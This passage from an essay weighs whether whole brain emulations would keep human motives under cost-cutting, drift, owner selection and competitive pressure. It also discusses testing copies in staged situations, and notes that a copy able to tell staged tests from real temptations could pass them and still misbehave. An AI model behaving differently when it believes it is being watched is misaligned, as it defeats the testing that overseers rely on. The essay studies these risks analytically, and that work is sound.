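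Some supporters of emulation have argued that cheaper emulations are unlikely to lose their human motivations, because emulation is nearly all-or-nothing and a copy that works at all will also have motives close to the original's. The post's author doubts that ability and goodness are so tightly linked. Some people with very little empathy are highly capable, which supports the author's view.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI considered the extreme case, a network trained only to predict neural activity. Thiergart thought a network about the size of GPT-4 or its successor might be able to do this with enough good recordings, but worried that it would be powerful without being reliably human. Dalrymple largely agreed and preferred to measure the physical causes of the activity, so that the quirks of any machine learning used in the process would no longer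 matter. This approach works only if the measurements include all the important causes.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, was more hopeful. He argued that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise when something is seriously wrong, and that even then the failures are usually "human, all too human". He acknowledged the danger of a "humanish" system that looks similar but works differently, but he expected that researchers could check whether a response in the model had causes like those in a living brain. He also cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be the real thing.

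Dennett's principle is less reassuring about cheap emulations. A full emulation needs tens of thousands of chips, and distillation is meant to find something simpler that passes the same tests.

Sandberg suggested testing reconstruction methods on an artificial network that performs a known computation. Researchers would convert the network into realistic neurons and wiring, produce fake scans of the result, and see whether their methods could recover the original computation from the scans. Developers could similarly test simplifications meant to reduce computation, by applying them to a network with a known goal and checking whether it still pursued that goal. A failure would be a good reason to reject the method, but a success would be weak evidence that it preserves something as complicated as a person's conscience.

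### How easily personality changes

According to the memo behind the 20,000-chip estimate, personality seems to be quite sensitive to the update rules, which govern how synapses and neurons change over minutes to years. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and lack of sleep both impair memory formation. By the memo's account, an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably resemble the original person after long use of a drug, with altered learning, emotions and personality.

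In a 2009 trial, the antidepressant paroxetine seems to have changed patients' personalities by more than the relief of their depression would explain. Tony Tang and colleagues gave 240 adults with major depression paroxetine, cognitive therapy or a placebo. Patients on paroxetine changed 6.8 times as much in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally.

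The memo's genetic example is weaker. It concerns a variant that changes a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. In 2001, Michael Egan and colleagues found that the variant explained 4 percent of the variation in one kind of error on a card-sorting test. But in 2008, Jennifer Barnett and colleagues pooled the available studies and found little if any effect on most cognitive tests.

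The memo contrasts the update rules with the brain's fast signalling, which it describes as fairly robust because patients can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak. But benzodiazepines, one of the memo's own examples, work by strengthening fast inhibitory signals, so a small error in fast signalling might matter too.

Being able to think and speak is also poor evidence that someone's motives have survived. Damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes can make a patient irresponsible and indifferent to others while leaving their measured intelligence almost intact. The location of the damage matters as much as the amount. One reader of the uploading dialogue pointed out that losing 1 percent of the brain's neurons could destroy the whole thalamus, a hub that most sensory signals pass through, but a person might not notice a much larger loss spread thinly across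 the brain.

Not every error would make an emulation dangerous. People who take antidepressants still have human motives, and many of them are better off. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise become a somewhat different but decent person. The greater danger is an error that pushes the emulation into a state no living brain could reach, because experience with people would then be a poor guide to its behaviour.

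### What accurate learning rules would cost

The right learning rules are hard to find because researchers can't watch them operate in enough detail. The microscopes that resolve synapses need dead tissue, so they can't follow the same synapse for a week. Some learning may also happen outside synapses. Another reader of the dialogue cited the roundworm *C. elegans*, which resets its preferred temperature by making new proteins inside a neuron over several hours.

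The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them for a set time, and then preserving them to measure their molecules. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. But most differences between people are probably in the brain's wiring rather than its update rules, so researchers might have to do most of this work only once.

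The running cost depends on where the rules store their information. Suppose an accurate rule needs one more 32-bit number for every synapse:

170 trillion × 4 bytes = 680 terabytes, or 8,500 H100s

At $2 per chip-hour, that adds $17,000 to the cost of every emulated hour. Ten such numbers would add $170,000, more than four times the central estimate of the total cost. Storing information about a whole neuron, such as which of its genes are active, costs far less. A thousand 32-bit numbers per neuron would need only about 4,300 H100s. Modeling hormones that act on whole regions would add almost nothing. Reproducing human motivations faithfully could therefore be fairly cheap if they depend on the state of whole cells, but very expensive if they depend on many molecules at each synapse.

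### How errors add up over the years

An emulation is faithful if it changes only in ways the person might have changed. It doesn't have to live exactly the life the original would have lived, since even two perfect copies of one person would grow apart as they had different experiences.

Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. If each day's learning adds a small random error, the errors partly cancel out, and the total after ten years (3,650 days) is typically about 60 times one day's error, the square root of the number of days. If the update rules are wrong in the same direction every day, the total is 3,650 times one day's error. Real brains have feedback that might limit this drift, but the model would have to reproduce that feedback correctly too.

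A project could avoid long-term drift by restarting its copies often. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests testing a saved copy exhaustively, including in staged situations, and replacing each working copy with a fresh one after a limited time. If the model were accurate for a day, the project could restart its copies every morning and use a model that needs less computing power but has poor long-term learning, though the copies would lose each day's memories.

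How much that matters depends on the work. In the comments on the uploading dialogue, the organiser guessed that a copy of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, made just before the exam and unable to change any synapses, could still solve the problems. Byrnes thought it possible, because the medallist would have done most of the learning in the preceding months, but he didn't think such copies would be much use if they couldn't master new subjects. Dalrymple thought they might be enough if people can break hard problems into small pieces that copies solve independently. But AI has advanced a great deal since that exchange in 2023, so emulations now have the least to offer over machine learning on short, separate pieces of work.

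Testing has limits even for a copy that never drifts. If a copy behaves well in 1,000 independent staged situations, its operators can be about 95 percent confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than three of every thousand similar ones. Real temptations may also differ from staged ones, especially if the copy can tell which is which.

### Sorting the savings

Nobody has tested how any of the proposed methods for reducing computation affects a person's motives, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on what each method changes.

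| Saving | What it changes | Risk to motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Speed and price only | Very low |
| Exact event-driven updates | When the computer does the calculations, but not their results | Very low |
| 16-bit numbers | Small differences, which rounding can erase | Low for fast signals, higher for learning |
| Simpler neurons | How a neuron combines its inputs | Moderate, but tests might reveal problems quickly |
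| Pruning weak synapses | Which connections later learning can strengthen | Moderate to high |
| Simpler plasticity | How experience changes the person | High, and slow to show |
| Distillation | The whole mechanism | High, especially over long periods |

Event-driven updating is safe only where the equations have an exact solution between spikes, as they do for the synapses in the detailed scenario. If a synapse's strength depends on calcium in a more complicated way, skipping the steps between spikes could change the learning that occurs at that synapse.

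Rounding could erase some of what an emulation learns. A 16-bit number can't record a change smaller than about 0.05 percent of its value, so if a habit forms through thousands of smaller changes, the computer could round each of them to zero. Programmers can reduce the problem by rounding up or down at random, which preserves the changes on average, or by keeping the learning variables at 32 bits, which takes more memory.

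Pruning removes synapses that have little effect now, but the person may be about to strengthen some of them. Developers could at least leave the regions responsible for basic drives intact. The regions outside the cortex together have only about 6 percent of the brain's synapses, so sparing them would require little extra computing. This wouldn't protect whatever the person had learned about right and wrong that is stored in the cortex.

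A cautious developer would therefore keep all the synapses and store the learning variables at full precision. That takes about 56,000 H100s, which would cost $112,000 an hour to run and raise the overhead from 133 to about 370. Chips designed for emulation might lower it to between 75 and 190. Without distillation, the best-case overhead of 2 depends on pruning, simpler neurons and leaving out part of the cortex, all of which could change the person.

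### What owners would do to their emulations

A faithful emulation might not stay faithful after its owner puts it to work. Shulman describes how an owner could save an emulated worker at peak productivity, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. This might multiply output several times without changing the brain model. But most people would object to being deleted after a task, so owners would favour people who didn't mind. Even if every copy were faithful, the emulated population would have unusual attitudes to life and death.

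Shulman also imagines owners testing different training methods, or software changes that mimic drugs and brain surgery, on thousands or millions of copies and then keeping the most productive. Most changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. If a change raised output at some risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force everyone to adopt it.

Selecting emulations for productivity can make a rare change in motivation common. Suppose an owner tries 1,000 changes, each on a different copy, and ten of them happen to destroy the copy's interest in anything except work. If those ten copies are also the most productive and the owner keeps only the top ten, every remaining copy will be interested only in work.

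High computing costs offer some protection against breeding emulations for obedience or output. Testing a million altered copies for an hour each would cost $40 billion at $40,000 an hour, but $2 million if distillation reduced the cost to $2 an hour. The savings that make emulations competitive would also make this breeding much easier.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways such competition could end badly. In the first, uploads save effort by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, handle language and eventually make their personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result may be a rich and complex economy with no one conscious in it. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but competition has eliminated humour, love, play and everything else that doesn't raise output.

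An emulated researcher would have a strong incentive to start down the first path, because a machine-learning system could do much of the work for about a hundredth of the cost. Delegating calculations wouldn't change the researcher's values, but also delegating decisions about what to work on and whom to trust would be dangerous, because the researcher's human motives would then have little influence on the result.

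Bostrom's scenarios depend on cheap copying. Uploads could double their numbers in days, so without limits on reproduction their incomes would fall to subsistence level, and anyone who spent time on things other than work would struggle to survive. If an upload cost $40,000 an hour to run, few employers would want even one. A sponsor running 100 trusted researchers could also decide not to let them reproduce. But it would be spending $35 billion a year and might be losing a race, so it would face pressure to approve changes that made them more productive.

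Robin Hanson expects emulations to change much less. In *The Age of Em*, he foresees employers training an emulation, or "em", for a job and copying it a million times, yet he describes the result as "recognizably human". His main reason is that copying a mind doesn't require understanding it. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares an em to an old computer program running on a new machine through an emulator, which works even if nobody knows how the program works. Without understanding a mind, people can make small adjustments to it but can't easily redesign it. Salamon and Shulman made a similar point when they compared the brain to "spaghetti code", tangled software that is hard to improve one part at a time.

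Hanson also limits his forecast to the period before the economy changes again. That period could be short in calendar time, because he thinks the em economy might double every few weeks. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that the analysis tacitly assumes ems are as human as we are. He argued that if Hanson were really agnostic about that, about half the book would have been about biological people instead of roughly 2 percent.

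Hanson's argument is persuasive for emulations that copy the brain's mechanism and need a lot of computing power. It is less persuasive for those that need little, because a developer who knew enough to simplify a brain safely would probably also know enough to redesign it. An owner could also change emulations through selection without understanding how they work, as breeders changed animals long before anyone knew about genes. Tangled code would slow this down, but it wouldn't stop an owner who could run a million trials.

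Bostrom thought that if competition did lead in this direction, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it. Shulman hoped that carefully chosen early emulations could provide that coordination, with teams of trusted copies enforcing agreements and regularly returning to their saved states. The same method could keep a dictatorship's police loyal forever, because it would preserve whatever motives the first copies had. The outcome would therefore depend on who chose those copies.

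### Copying the drives without the person

Byrnes wants brain maps mainly to explain the circuits behind people's social and moral drives, and favours building something similar into an AI. If these circuits allow people to be kind, a sufficiently similar design might allow an AI to be kind too.

This could be much cheaper than emulating a person. Even a detailed simulation of everything outside the cortex, with about 10 trillion synapses at about 20 bytes each, would take only about 2,600 H100s, or $5,200 an hour. Byrnes's approach should need far less computing, because it aims to understand the drives well enough to write them as a reward function, which determines the outcomes an AI learns to seek. Ordinary machine learning could do the rest, so the system would also get cheaper as machine learning did.

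Giving an AI human drives without emulating a particular person would lose the main attraction of emulation, which is that developers could choose an adult whose character other people already knew. People with much the same drives become nurses, swindlers and dictators, depending partly on what they learn. An AI would also learn differently from a child. It might have no body, no parents and no period of being weaker than everyone around it, so the same drive for approval could lead it to value something different.

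In a discussion under the 2026 post, its author doubted that work on drives alone would reveal whether an intelligent mind would keep its values as it learned to understand and change itself. Byrnes answered that every generation hands the world to successors whose decisions it can't predict, and that the results may still be good if those successors have good dispositions. The author replied that we know human successors have our values because they are human, but that designing a new mind with values we like is a different challenge.

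Byrnes's comparison with future generations would be stronger for a whole brain emulation, which keeps the human learning system as well as the drives. If an AI had only the drives, its developers would need separate evidence that those drives had produced humane motives. They would again have to judge what training had produced, which is the problem emulation was supposed to avoid.
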